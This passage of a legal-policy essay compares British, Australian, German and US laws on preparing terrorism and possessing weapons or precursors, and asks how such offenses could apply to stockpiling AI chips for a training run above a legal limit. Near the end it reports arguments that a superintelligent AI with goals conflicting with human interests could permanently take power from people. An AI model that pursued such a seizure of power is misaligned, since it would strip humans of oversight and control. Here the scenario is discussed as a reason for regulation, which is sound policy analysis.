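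The Lords left the excuse to the jury unless no reasonable jury could accept it. Neither G's wish to annoy the officers nor his illness qualified. In a chip case, a smuggler who proved that the chips were going to China rather than to a forbidden run would be acquitted under the Court of Appeal's approach but not under the Lords'.

Jobe's case shows how an open-ended excuse can make it hard for a defendant to decide how to plead. He pleaded guilty in February 2008, withdrew the plea after the more generous ruling, and pleaded guilty again after the Lords reversed it. By then he had been in custody for more than two years. The judge had indicated a sentence that would mean almost immediate release, while a trial might have led to a longer one. He told the European Court of Human Rights that nobody could know in advance which excuses a jury would consider reasonable. The court rejected his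 complaint because a new offense is always somewhat uncertain until judges have interpreted it.

The Lords did limit the information that section 58 covers, holding that Parliament could not have intended to criminalize information that many people use for everyday purposes, such as an ordinary street map, just because a terrorist might also find it useful. *K v Regina* had set a related limit, which still stands. Prosecutors can call evidence to explain what a document means, such as by decoding it, but cannot use outside evidence of a terrorist plan to bring an innocuous document within the section.

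A similar rule for objects would exclude chips, because they are in everyday commercial use. It might cover a configuration file, because an engineer could explain to a jury that its numbers describe a run of 3 × 10^25 operations. But the professor who wrote such a file to estimate costs would also fall within the offense and have to rely on the excuse.

Since 2019, section 58 has expressly recognized journalism and academic research as reasonable excuses, so the professor would probably be safe, but a curious hobbyist might not be. *(Un)reasonable excuses*, a law journal article, proposes replacing the excuse with a broad defense of having a "lawful object". The Supreme Court interpreted those words generously in *R v Copeland* (2020), a case about a separate explosives law, holding by three to two that private experimentation and self-education can be lawful objects if the person has no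 unlawful purpose.

### How definite the plan must be

Australia's Criminal Code has two offenses that resemble the British ones. Section 101.6 covers any act done to prepare for or plan a terrorist act and carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Section 101.4 covers possessing a thing connected with preparation for a terrorist act. The maximum is 15 years if the person knows of the connection and 10 if they are reckless about it.

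Under a recklessness standard, the offense could apply to the test supplier while the chips were still in its warehouse, because its manager suspects what the customer plans to do with them. But section 101.4 also contains a defense for someone who did not intend the possession to facilitate terrorism. The accused only has to point to evidence that they lacked this intent, and an ordinary sale at an ordinary price would help show it.

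The leading case on the Australian offenses concerned Faheem Khalid Lodhi, a Sydney architect. In October 2003, he obtained maps of the electricity grid and asked a chemical company about materials that could be used in explosives, in both cases under the name of an invented business. He also had handwritten notes on making explosives. The prosecution could not say exactly what he planned to attack or how.

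In *Lodhi v The Queen* (2006), the New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal held that Parliament had meant to cover an offender who, in Chief Justice Spigelman's words, "has not decided precisely what he or she intends to do". A jury later convicted Lodhi, and the judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison for the inquiry about chemicals. The prosecution still had to prove that he was preparing for a terrorist act, and the maps, notes and false names helped prove this.

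Germany's version, section 89a of its Criminal Code, dates from 2009 and is narrower in two ways. The attack must be a killing or hostage-taking that could threaten the security of the state or undermine its constitutional principles. The accused must also have done something the statute lists, such as obtaining explosives, storing materials essential for making them, or training with them. The sentence is six months to ten years. A court can reduce or waive it if the person voluntarily gives up the preparation and helps avert the danger.

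In May 2014, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, heard the appeal of a man convicted under section 89a after trying to make an explosive device at home. The judges held that the section was constitutional only if courts read it narrowly. Because buying or storing something can be an ordinary act, they required that the accused had firmly decided to carry out the attack, not just accepted it as a possibility. They sent the case back because the lower court had not properly established that the man had decided this.

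The Australian and German rulings can be reconciled. Lodhi's case was about how detailed a plan must be, whereas the German court asked whether the person had decided to attack at all. German law doesn't require a fixed date or victim either. A chip statute could follow both rulings by requiring proof that the directors had decided to exceed the legal limit, but allowing a conviction even if they had not chosen the model's design, its training data or a launch date.

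This would protect a firm whose board was still debating whether to break the law, but not necessarily the waiting firm, because a court could treat its conditional decision as a settled one.

| Offense | Conduct | Mental state | Defense | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2006 Act, s. 5 | Any preparation | Intent to commit or assist terrorism | None specific | Life |
| UK, 2000 Act, s. 57 | Possessing an article | Reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose; proof of that purpose if the accused raises an innocent one | Innocent purpose | 15 years |
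| UK, 2000 Act, s. 58 | Collecting, possessing or viewing useful information | Knowing what kind of information it is | Reasonable excuse | 15 years |
| Australia, s. 101.4 | Possessing a thing connected with terrorist preparation | Knowledge of the connection, or recklessness | No intention to facilitate terrorism | 15 years, or 10 for recklessness |
| Australia, s. 101.6 | Any act of preparation or planning | Intent | None specific | Life |
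| Germany, s. 89a | An act on a statutory list | Firm decision to commit the attack | Reduced or no punishment for voluntarily giving up | 10 years |

### Fertilizer in a London storage unit

The best-known British stockpiling case, *R v Khyam*, came out of a police investigation called Operation Crevice. In November 2003, Anthony Garcia bought 600 kilograms of ammonium nitrate fertilizer from an agricultural merchant in Sussex. His group kept it in a self-storage unit in Hanwell, west London. Farmers routinely use this fertilizer, but it can also be used to make explosives.

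In February 2004, staff at the storage company became suspicious and called the police, who secretly replaced the fertilizer with a harmless substance. An undercover officer posed as a receptionist at the company. The police kept watching for several more weeks and arrested the group at the end of March.

By then, investigators had evidence beyond the fertilizer. They had bugged the group's conversations and heard its leader, Omar Khyam, and others discuss possible targets, including a London nightclub and a shopping center. They had found aluminum powder, another possible bomb ingredient, at Khyam's family home. An associate in Canada had been working on a remote-controlled detonator. Mohammed Junaid Babar, an American who had attended a training camp in Pakistan with members of the group, testified for the prosecution.

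The group had not built a bomb or settled on a target, so an attempt charge would probably have failed. Section 5 did not yet exist. Prosecutors charged seven men with conspiracy to cause explosions likely to endanger life. They added section 57 charges against Khyam, Garcia and Nabeel Hussain over the fertilizer, and against Khyam and his brother, Shujah Mahmood, over the aluminum powder.

In April 2007, after a trial of more than a year, the jury convicted five of the men of conspiracy, and the judge gave them life sentences. The jury also convicted Khyam and Garcia of possessing the fertilizer for terrorism, and Khyam of possessing the powder. It acquitted Hussain and Mahmood on every charge, so it did not treat everyone whom prosecutors had linked to the materials as a terrorist.

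The storage staff had good reason to be suspicious, because few people keep more than half a ton of fertilizer in a city storage unit. The secret planner's landlord would have less reason, because 10,000 chips in a data center look normal. The landlord might notice that no customers ever called, but that is a much weaker clue.

### Ammunition and chemicals in Sydney

In the Australian case, a group of men in Sydney that included Mohamed Ali Elomar dealt with several shops and suppliers between 2004 and November 2005. They bought thousands of rounds of ammunition, ordered laboratory equipment and tried to collect large amounts of chemicals. The chemicals had ordinary uses, but someone with the right instructions could have made explosives from them.

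The men used false names and registered mobile phones to people who didn't exist. They had instructions for making explosives and a large amount of material praising violent attacks. The authorities had recorded many of their telephone calls. The prosecution argued that the men wanted to retaliate for Australia's part in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. It did not identify a target, which was not required after *Lodhi*.

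Prosecutors charged five of the men with conspiring to do acts in preparation for a terrorist act. The charge combined two inchoate offenses, so prosecutors had to prove only an agreement to prepare and an overt act. A jury convicted all five in October 2009. In *R v Elomar* (2010), Justice Anthony Whealy sentenced them to between 23 and 28 years in prison, although nobody had been hurt and the men had not finished a bomb.

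Four others pleaded guilty to lesser offenses. One of them, Khaled Sharrouf, admitted possessing six clocks and 140 batteries connected with preparation for a terrorist act. Almost every household has clocks and batteries, so his possession of them was a crime only because they were connected with that preparation and he knew it.

False names would also be useful evidence against the secret planner, but weaker than in a case involving laboratory chemicals. A person buying those chemicals rarely has an honest reason to use a false name, while a company buying chips may want to hide the purchase from its competitors.

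### Charges, convictions and the reviewers

Prosecutors use the British offenses regularly but not often. The Home Office's *Operation of police powers under the Terrorism Act 2000 and subsequent legislation* (2026) reports 3,034 terrorism arrests in Great Britain in 2025, more than nine in ten of them for supporting Palestine Action, a protest group that the government banned in July 2025. The other 255 arrests, which are more informative about preparation, had led to charges against 74 people by early February 2026. Twelve of the 74 faced a charge under section 5 and ten under section 58. Another 49 people had been released without charge.

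Courts in England and Wales convicted 62 of the 67 terrorism defendants (93%) whose trials ended in 2025, and 36 of the 62 had pleaded guilty. The most serious offense was under section 5 for seven of those convicted and under section 58 for ten. None of the five people acquitted had a main charge under either section. Section 57 was not among the four offenses with the most convictions.

These numbers include each person only under their most serious offense, so they understate how often prosecutors use section 58, which they often add to a more serious charge. The newer Home Office release, from October 2026, reports 3,867 terrorism arrests in the year to June and a record 275 people in custody for terrorism and connected offenses.

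A conviction rate of 93% suggests that prosecutors choose their cases carefully. One reason may be that the Director of Public Prosecutions, the head of the prosecution service, must consent to charges under these sections. The Lords relied on this safeguard in Jobe's case, noting that not every breach of section 58 deserved a prosecution. In *R v Gul* (2013), however, the Supreme Court was uneasy about legislation so broad that its fairness depended on a prosecutor's restraint. The conviction rate excludes people whom the police searched or arrested but never charged. A chip statute could therefore have a high conviction rate even if seizures halted many lawful buyers' work for months.

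Britain has an independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, a lawyer with access to secret material who reports on how the laws work. David Anderson, who held the post from 2011 to 2017, accepted that the police sometimes need to act before an attempt, but warned that offenses that reach people earlier in their preparations are open to abuse. His successor, Max Hill, said in 2017 that thought can be terrorism only when combined with steps toward action.

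Jonathan Hall, who became reviewer in 2019, examined the opposite problem after a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024. The killer had made the poison ricin and had an al-Qaeda training manual. He pleaded guilty under section 58 to possessing the manual, but the authorities found no political, religious or other ideological cause behind the attack. If they had discovered his plans beforehand, they could not have used section 5, because he was not preparing for terrorism as the law defines it.

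Hall advised against widening the definition of terrorism to cover such cases, because people with no connection to terrorism could then face the exceptional police powers and offenses in terrorism law. In March 2025, he recommended a separate offense of preparing a mass killing, whatever the motive. The government said it would legislate.

### What carries over to chips

Like the Southport killer, a commercial developer would fall outside the terrorism offenses because it would lack the required cause. In British law, terrorism must advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause and involve something like serious violence, danger to life or a serious risk to public safety. Unless it involves firearms or explosives, it must also be designed to influence a government or intimidate the public. Australian law similarly requires a cause and an intention to coerce or intimidate.

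The British definition of terrorism would almost certainly not cover a firm that trains an AI model in secret, even if the training run endangered the public. Such a firm wants to make money. Some developers believe in building powerful AI as a matter of principle, and a court might call that an ideological cause, but a firm that trains a model in secret isn't trying to intimidate anyone.

A chip statute could solve this problem by naming the target offense instead of terrorism. Section 5 shows that the wording would need few other changes. The *Explosive Substances Act 1883*, an older English example, punishes any act done with intent to cause an explosion likely to endanger life, whatever the motive.

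Losing the ideological element would also change the evidence. In London and Sydney, recordings and extremist material helped juries infer what the defendants wanted the fertilizer and chemicals for. A firm with a commercial motive would leave no similar evidence, because its law-abiding competitors also want to build a profitable model. Prosecutors would have to rely on documents about the training run itself, such as a plan for 3 × 10^25 operations. These would be harder to find than propaganda, but they would be better evidence because they show what the firm intends to do, while propaganda shows only what a person believes.

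An offense like section 57 would transfer less well to AI chips. Very few people have an innocent reason to keep a detonator, so suspecting someone because they have one is usually justified. Most owners of AI chips have an innocent reason to have them, so the offense would need to require other suspicious circumstances, such as false statements to an inspector. Legislatures can also make the offense apply once someone holds a certain quantity, as some weapons laws do.

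The excuse would matter more to companies than the formal burden of proof. The cloud company could easily produce some evidence of a lawful business, but it might have to disclose confidential customer contracts to do so. The university could rely on an exception for research like the one in section 58, but the secret planner could also use an exception that broad by calling its forbidden run an experiment. Parliament could exempt academic research from a law about reading terrorist manuals because reading one is not itself an attack. A training run is the prohibited act even when scientists carry it out, so the exception would have to cover studying or planning such a run on paper but not preparing to carry it out.

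## Weapons law: suspicious quantities, parts and precursors

Many ingredients of weapons and illegal drugs have ordinary uses. Metalworkers use cyanide for electroplating, hairdressers bleach hair with hydrogen peroxide, and people with colds take pseudoephedrine, which others use to make methamphetamine. Legislatures could not ban these things outright, so they wrote narrower laws to punish people who collect them to commit crimes. Some laws apply to anyone who holds more of a substance than a peaceful purpose would explain. Others treat a set of parts as if it were already a weapon, make the owner of explosives justify having them, or require sellers to keep records and report strange orders.

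A law on chips could copy any of these methods, but they work for weapons largely because the materials are rare or few people need them in large quantities, and because investigators know what the materials can be used to make.

### More than a peaceful purpose explains

Section 175 of the US federal criminal code contains two biological weapons offenses. Subsection (a) prohibits making, stockpiling or possessing a biological agent or toxin "for use as a weapon", with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Subsection (b) prohibits knowingly possessing an agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity "not reasonably justified" by protective work, genuine research or another peaceful purpose, with a maximum sentence of ten years. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* describes subsection (b) as the broader prohibition.

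Prosecutors who use subsection (b) don't have to prove a plan to hurt anyone. For example, if someone has extracted enough ricin, a poison found in castor beans, to kill hundreds of people, prosecutors only have to show that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies having that much.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has joined, goes further. Under Article II, every toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, and the exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The treaty's drafters did not want to rely on a list of banned poisons, because chemists could always invent new ones. A waterworks can keep tons of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but a person with the same amount in a garage would struggle to name a permitted purpose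 for that much.

Congress put the criterion into criminal law in 1998, in sections 229 and 229F of the same code. The permitted purposes include any peaceful purpose related to industry, farming, research or medicine, according to the statutory text quoted in Arms Control Law's *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court* (2014).

Hessam Ghane, a Missouri chemist, kept 177 grams of potassium cyanide under his kitchen sink. Prosecutors said he had stolen it from a community college laboratory and meant either to kill himself or to harm federal employees, according to The Pitch's *Hessam Ghane gets eight years for possessing cyanide*. The first jury could not reach a verdict. A second jury convicted him in December 2010 of stockpiling, retaining and possessing a chemical weapon, according to the appeal opinion on Leagle, a legal database. He received a sentence of eight years and one month.

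*Terror Law's Long Reach Challenged* (Emshwiller and Fields, 2012) points out that Ghane would probably not have broken federal law if he had wanted to kill himself with a gun. But his cyanide could have killed several hundred people, so suicide alone could not explain the quantity.

A rule that covers every toxic chemical also covers many household products. In *Bond v. United States*, federal prosecutors used the federal chemical weapons statute against Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist who had spread toxic chemicals on the property of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor thumb burn. Bond's conduct seemed to fit the statute's literal terms, according to a Marquette Law School commentary. But Chief Justice Roberts wrote that, on the government's reading, a parent who considered poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar would possess a chemical weapon. The US Supreme Court held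 in 2014 that the statute did not cover a local crime like Bond's, because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to take over the states' ordinary policing of assaults.

Lower courts have since confined *Bond* to minor cases. In *United States v. Levenderis* (2015), the Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction under section 175(a) of a man who had kept ricin in a can at home. He had told the FBI it was ant poison but later admitted that he had thought about using it to kill himself, threaten his cousin or kill his stepfather, plans as local as Bond's. In *United States v. Fries* (2015), the Ninth Circuit upheld a chemical weapons conviction over homemade chlorine bombs that had forced an entire neighborhood to evacuate. In *United States v. Ryan*, which concerned the radioactive substance polonium-210, the defendant conceded that it was rare and dangerous.

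The quantity rules can still cause trouble for innocent owners. In 2004, police in Buffalo, New York, noticed petri dishes and other laboratory equipment in the home of Steven Kurtz, an art professor who used harmless bacteria in his exhibitions. The FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. A grand jury charged him only with fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008.

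### When a number of chips is suspicious

A similar rule for accelerators might forbid anyone to hold more chips than a lawful purpose reasonably justifies. One advantage over the law of attempt is that prosecutors could test the secret planner's cover story without finding the directors' signed plan. An expert could estimate how many chips a customer-support chatbot needs, and a chatbot without customers needs very few.

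However, the firm could easily choose a better story. It could call itself a new cloud company and say it was buying chips for customers it hoped to find, as a real cloud company might in its first year. An experiment needs only a small amount of ricin, and other scientists can check that amount, but a cloud company's need for chips depends on a forecast of demand. A wildly optimistic forecast may still be honest.

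Chips, unlike poisons, can also be reused. The amount of a poison limits the harm it can do, whereas the number of chips mainly determines how fast a run goes. The table gives the approximate number of H100s needed, at 40% utilization, for a lawful run just below the limit and for the secret planner's forbidden run.

| Size of run | Done in 30 days | Done in 90 days | Done in 180 days | Done in a year |
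|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24 operations (lawful) | 8,700 | 2,900 | 1,400 | 700 |
| 3 × 10^25 operations (forbidden) | 28,900 | 9,600 | 4,800 | 2,400 |

A firm with 9,000 chips might therefore be planning a lawful one-month run or a forbidden three-month run. If the firm says it is in a hurry, 9,000 chips is a reasonable number for the lawful run.

A quantity rule works better for rented computing, which customers often reserve in chip-hours. Chip-hours resemble grams of a chemical because they limit the total size of a run. The lawful run in the table needs about 6 million chip-hours and the forbidden one about 21 million. A customer who reserved 21 million for a single job and described it as the smaller run would have to explain a large excess, though restarts, failed experiments and poor utilization could account for some of it.

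Copying the general purpose criterion would be more drastic, because it would make every large cluster illegal unless its owner intended it for permitted purposes and its size fitted those purposes. The chemical statute covers millions of people in theory, but prosecutors have brought only a handful of cases, according to Marquette Law School. People who own bleach don't worry about the statute because prosecuting them would be absurd, but a firm that had spent $340 million on chips would have less reason to feel safe. Its lenders and insurers would want to know whether the investment was legal, and an assurance that prosecutors are usually sensible would not satisfy them.

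### A set of parts as a weapon

American firearms law covers people who own all the parts of a weapon but have not assembled them. Under 26 U.S.C. 5845(f), a "destructive device" includes bombs, grenades, and any combination of parts "either designed or intended" for turning something into such a device, if a person could readily assemble one from them. Possessing an unregistered device can bring ten years in prison.

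The word "intended" matters when the parts have ordinary uses. In *United States v. Fredman* (1987), a federal appeals court held that components of commercial explosives did not count as a destructive device without proof that the owner intended to use them as a weapon. If the parts are designed for a bomb, their design can prove that intent.

Most of the reasoning that could apply to chips comes from a case about the Contender, a single-shot pistol made by Thompson/Center Arms. For a short time in 1985, the company also made a kit containing a shoulder stock and a 21-inch barrel. With both pieces attached, the pistol became an ordinary rifle, which federal law did not specially regulate. A buyer who attached the stock but kept the pistol's 10-inch barrel would have a short-barreled rifle, which required registration and a $200 tax. The government argued that selling the pistol and kit together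 amounted to making the short-barreled rifle.

The company won five to four in the US Supreme Court, in *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms Co* (1992). Justice Souter's opinion, which two other justices joined, accepted that unassembled parts can count as a weapon if they can be assembled into nothing else, or if they include a lawful gun and a part whose only use with that gun is to convert it into an illegal one. The Contender package was different, because a customer might well want both a pistol and a normal rifle. The statute did not clearly cover a package with an obvious lawful use, and violating it could be a crime even without willfulness. Souter therefore applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve an ambiguous criminal law in favor of the accused. Justices Scalia and Thomas agreed with the result for different reasons.

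*Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), a more recent US Supreme Court decision, concerned kits for making guns at home. Police had sent about 1,600 untraceable "ghost guns" to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022, the firearms bureau, ATF, adopted a rule that treated some kits as firearms, so sellers would have to get a license, add serial numbers and run background checks. The "Buy Build Shoot" kit contained every part of a semiautomatic pistol. An ATF tester who had never seen the kit before built a gun from it in 21 minutes with common tools and YouTube instructions.

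The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the Gun Control Act could cover such kits. Justice Gorsuch compared them to a table from IKEA, which people call a table while it is still in the box. The Act also applies to starter guns that a person can convert in less than an hour to fire bullets, and the kit took no longer to assemble. But the Court recognized that a kit might be so incomplete or awkward to assemble that nobody could fairly call it a weapon, just as few people would call a pile of unfinished logs a table. It did not say how complete or easy to assemble a kit must be to count as one. ATF's test considers the time, expertise and equipment needed to finish the weapon and whether the missing parts are easy to get.

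### Chips, networking and code as a kit

Suppose a legislature treated accelerators, networking equipment and training code as the parts of a forbidden run and applied this reasoning to them.

Nobody could readily start a run with chips that are still in boxes. The secret planner needs months of installation and testing, a suitable building and a team of skilled engineers. Its stockpile is closer to the logs than to the pistol kit on every factor in ATF's test.

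Once the cluster is working, a test based on readiness would cover too much. Engineers with the code and data in place could start the forbidden run in minutes, faster than the tester built the pistol, but the university and the cloud company could do the same with their machines. Anyone who can carry out a run of 9 × 10^24 operations can exceed the legal limit by letting it continue for a few more days. The test would therefore cover every well-run training cluster, yet miss the stockpile at the earlier stage, when action would be most useful.

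A working cluster is also much like the Contender package, because the same parts can be used lawfully or unlawfully. Only the configuration file points to the unlawful use. The file differs from the part in *Thompson/Center* that has no use except to convert a lawful gun, because an engineer can replace 20 trillion training tokens with 5 trillion by editing one line. The prosecution would therefore have to prove that the firm meant to use the file as written.

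The version of the rule in section 5845(f), which includes parts "intended" for the crime, therefore fits chips best. A legislature could punish anyone who has assembled everything needed for a forbidden run and intends to carry it out. In the United States, this would add little, because the same facts would probably amount to an attempt. In England, it would let the police arrest the secret planner's directors before the launch, perhaps weeks earlier than the law of attempt allows.

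Weapons law also covers people who keep the parts in different places. The definition of a machine gun includes any combination of parts from which one could be assembled, if one person possesses or controls them all. The US Supreme Court noted in *Thompson/Center* that the parts don't have to be near one another. A similar clause would cover a firm that kept its chips in one warehouse, its network switches in another and its code on a laptop.

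A kit rule could also trigger a licensing duty instead of a ban, as it did in *VanDerStok*. The kits stayed legal, and ATF's rule mainly affected how businesses sold them. Justice Kavanaugh still worried that an honest seller might not know whether a particular kit was covered, but he was reassured that most violations had to be willful. Justice Sotomayor pointed out that a manufacturer could send a product to ATF for a ruling. Cluster owners would need a similar procedure, since the line between a collection of equipment and a working training system is at least as unclear.

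### Explosives in suspicious circumstances

Britain's Parliament passed the Explosive Substances Act 1883 very quickly because of fears of Irish nationalist terrorism. Section 4 allows a conviction without proof of the accused's purpose. It applies to anyone who makes or knowingly possesses an explosive substance in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion that it is not "for a lawful object", unless they can show that it is. The maximum sentence is now life in prison.

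This burden is heavier than the one in the terrorism possession offense, because the accused has to prove a lawful object on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. Denying any criminal purpose isn't enough. The Act defines explosive substances to include the materials for making them and any equipment intended for causing an explosion, so it can apply long before there is a bomb.

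Chez Copeland, a 22-year-old autistic man from Coventry, made at most about ten grams of a sensitive high explosive in his garden shed. He said that he became interested in explosives after watching *The Hurt Locker*, a film about a bomb disposal unit, and wanted to experiment with small detonations in his garden. The judge ruled before the trial that this could not be a defense.

In *R v Copeland* (2020), three of the five UK Supreme Court judges disagreed with the lower courts and held that a jury could consider Copeland's explanation that he had the explosive for experimentation and self-education. They regarded these as lawful objects, partly because Victorian legislation had allowed people to make small quantities of gunpowder for chemical experiments. They also held that the accused does not have to describe exactly how he will use the explosive. The two dissenting judges thought "personal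 experimentation" was too vague, because without some details a court could not tell whether the planned use was lawful.

The majority's limits on the defense matter more in practice than the disagreement. The accused's object must be wholly lawful, so the defense fails if the accused also had an unlawful one. It also fails if the accused knew that the experiments would injure other people or damage their property, or was reckless about that risk.

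In the Court of Appeal's *Flint & Anor, R v* (2020), two men tried to use the *Copeland* ruling to overturn earlier convictions. One, Anthony Holmes, had made explosives at home, he said out of "morbid curiosity". His explosions had broken greenhouse windows and a paving slab, and a neighbor had recorded nine incidents in ten days. The other, Simon Flint, had set off at least one homemade device in a garage where he stored other explosive substances. The court refused both applications and said that experiments that create a risk of harm to other people or their property fall outside the defense.

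Holmes did win one point. The trial judge had told the jury that Holmes could not have a lawful object because he had no license for his explosives. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that a person can break a licensing rule and still have a lawful object. Under a chip law with the same structure, a university that forgot to renew its registration would be penalized for that failure but not convicted of preparing a forbidden run.

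Hardly anyone has a good reason to own a homemade high explosive, so making the owner explain is fairly reasonable. A similar rule for chips, like one modeled on the terrorism possession offense, would have to require suspicious circumstances beyond ownership. Otherwise, the police could demand an explanation from every cloud company, and each would have to prove that it was more likely than not innocent.

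The *Copeland* majority's generous approach would also help the secret planner, who could say that the chips were for "serving customers" without giving details. The dissenting judges' approach suits companies better than hobbyists. A firm that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on chips normally has a business plan, a budget and correspondence with customers, and a court could reasonably expect to see them.

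The waiting firm would have serious difficulty defending itself under the 1883 Act's rule. It has a lawful object, since it uses its chips for smaller runs, but it has also decided to carry out a forbidden run if a rival violates the ban. English courts have accepted that an object can depend on a future event. In a 1983 case, a man had made petrol bombs for use only if rioters attacked his property again, and the Court of Appeal held that self-defense could be his lawful object. By the same reasoning, a forbidden run that depends on a rival's conduct could be an unlawful object, and the firm would then lose its defense even though its smaller runs are lawful. A firm waiting only for the ban's repeal would keep the defense.

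### Precursors: limits, records and reports

Precursor controls focus on ingredients and their sellers. The EU's Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars members of the public from buying, possessing or using certain explosives precursors above set concentrations. The limit for hydrogen peroxide is 12%, although a member state may license private buyers for solutions of up to 35%. The regulation allows no private licenses for the strongest ammonium nitrate fertilizers. A merchant in the EU could therefore no longer lawfully sell a private customer the sort of fertilizer that Omar Khyam's group kept in its London storage unit.

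Farmers and businesses can still buy these materials for their work, but the seller must record the buyer's identity, line of business and intended use. Sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions to the authorities within 24 hours. Warning signs include a customer who cannot plausibly explain the intended use, orders an unusual quantity or combination of products, refuses to show identification or insists on an unusual method of payment. Businesses must also report significant thefts and disappearances.

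American drug law has a similar system and adds serious crimes to it. Under 21 U.S.C. 841(c), it is a crime to possess a listed chemical with intent to make an illegal drug, or to possess or distribute one while knowing, or "having reasonable cause to believe", that someone will use it to make such a drug. Both offenses carry up to 20 years in prison if the chemical is on the stricter of two lists. A third offense covers people who split a transaction into small amounts to avoid the records and reports that a large one would require.

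Federal law limits a retail customer to 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine in a day and 9 grams in 30 days, and it requires stores to log sales. A patient who took the usual maximum dose of 240 milligrams every day would use 7.2 grams in 30 days. The monthly limit is therefore high enough for nearly every honest customer, but a person who wants to make methamphetamine in quantity has to buy from many stores or recruit other buyers.

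Prosecutors can then use the logs as evidence. In *United States v. Michael Wells* (2013), a Missouri man appealed after a jury convicted him of conspiring to make methamphetamine and of seven counts of possessing pseudoephedrine with intent to make the drug. He argued that the trial court should not have admitted the pseudoephedrine logs. The Eighth Circuit affirmed his convictions and his sentence of 267 months, more than 22 years.

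Accelerators have no equivalent of the monthly dose. The five largest cloud and internet firms might each buy hundreds of thousands of chips for lawful work, so a cap high enough to allow this would not hinder a secret planner who wanted 10,000. The EU's distinction between the public and businesses would not help either, because almost everyone who can afford a large cluster is a business. Pseudoephedrine is also used to make a well-known illegal drug, and a chemist can estimate how much of it a given quantity will yield, whereas the same chips can produce thousands of different models, nearly all of them lawful.

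Record-keeping and reporting rules would transfer to chips much better. Pharmacies make millions of pseudoephedrine sales, but there are far fewer large chip orders. Sellers could be required to register every order of 1,000 or more accelerators. NVIDIA's data center revenue from buyers other than the largest cloud and internet firms was $47.5 billion in its latest quarter. Even if all of it had come from orders of 1,000 chips, at the H100's launch price of $34,000 per chip there would have been about 1,400 orders, few enough for a small agency to read. Sales by other manufacturers and resellers would add to the total, and officials would still have to decide whether to believe what they read.

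American conspiracy law would probably allow the test supplier's manager to ship the order and say nothing. Under a reporting rule like the EU's, the excess networking equipment and the implausible chatbot story would be reasons to report the customer within a day. The authorities could then visit the secret planner months before the launch, without accusing the supplier of anything.

Copying the offense of selling with "reasonable cause to believe" would put the manager at much greater risk. American appeals courts have disagreed about how much that phrase depends on what the seller actually realized. If a jury could convict a manager for missing what a more careful one would have understood, suppliers would refuse unusual customers to protect themselves. New companies and foreign universities would probably be refused more often than a well-prepared offender with a convincing story.

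The offense of splitting transactions would be useful whatever form the register took. Without it, the secret planner could buy 900 chips through each of a dozen subsidiaries and stay below a threshold of 1,000. Cloud companies would also need to record large reservations, or an offender could avoid the register by renting chips.

### The international duty to criminalize preparation

National controls are of limited use if an offender can prepare in another country. The UN Security Council addressed this problem for weapons of mass destruction in Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in April 2004. The world had recently learned how much non-state actors could do, when the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan was found to have run a private network selling nuclear technology. Existing treaties mainly bound governments, and many countries had no suitable criminal laws covering individuals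 and companies.

The resolution requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. These laws must also prohibit attempting, assisting or financing any of these activities, or taking part as an accomplice. States must secure the related materials, keep track of them and control their export. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the duty binds even states that have not joined the weapons treaties.

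This duty doesn't extend to training AI models. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require states to prohibit dangerous AI development, but it doesn't specify what individuals could be prosecuted for. A clause modeled on Resolution 1540's list of offenses would fill that gap. It could require every member to criminalize acquiring chips for a forbidden training run, attempting the run and paying for it.

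Such a clause would leave some important differences between countries. Resolution 1540 requires laws against attempts but doesn't define an attempt, and each state adopts its laws under its own procedures. The United States and Britain could both comply yet disagree about whether the secret planner had committed an offense before it started the run. Preparing for a run of a few days may take months, so a treaty on chips would have to name the earlier acts that states must punish.

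A treaty would also have to use the word "acquire" more carefully than Resolution 1540 does. A nuclear weapon is itself prohibited, and no private person has a lawful reason to own one, whereas chips are only a means of committing the offense. If a treaty simply replaced "nuclear weapons" with "AI chips", it would bar cloud companies and universities, as well as people secretly planning an offense, from acquiring chips.

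## The case for and against punishing earlier

A legislature that copied terrorism or weapons law could punish the secret planner's directors months before they started a run. Economists have mostly asked how much harm such a law would prevent and at what cost, while philosophers have asked whether people who are still preparing deserve punishment. They disagree less if we treat stopping a person and punishing that person as separate decisions, because most reasons for acting early support stopping people more strongly than convicting them.

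### Harm that nobody can undo

Criminal courts normally punish harm that has already happened, in the hope of deterring the next offender. Scher and colleagues argue that this would not work for superintelligence, because a system whose goals conflicted with human interests might permanently take power from people, and nobody could then repair the damage or punish those responsible. They report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. Governments already require strict safeguards against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry.

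This argument is weakest where it links that danger to any particular training run. A limit of 10^25 operations measures size, which is only a rough guide to danger, and companies had already trained dozens of models above it by 2025. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. But they argue that better methods make models of a given size more capable every year, so past experience offers little reassurance, and that a limit set too high could be disastrous. These are reasonable grounds for a cautious limit but weaker grounds for long prison sentences, because someone preparing a run that might be dangerous is more like the operator of an unlicensed chemical plant than a bomber.

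Sorell, in *The Scope of Serious Crime and Preventive Justice*, defends very intrusive preventive measures, including crimes of preparation, for the gravest offenses, such as terrorist mass killing. But he objects to extending the idea of serious crime to much lesser offenses. A legislature that relied on his argument would have to show that a forbidden run is among the gravest crimes, and experts disagree about that.

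### Offenders who could not pay

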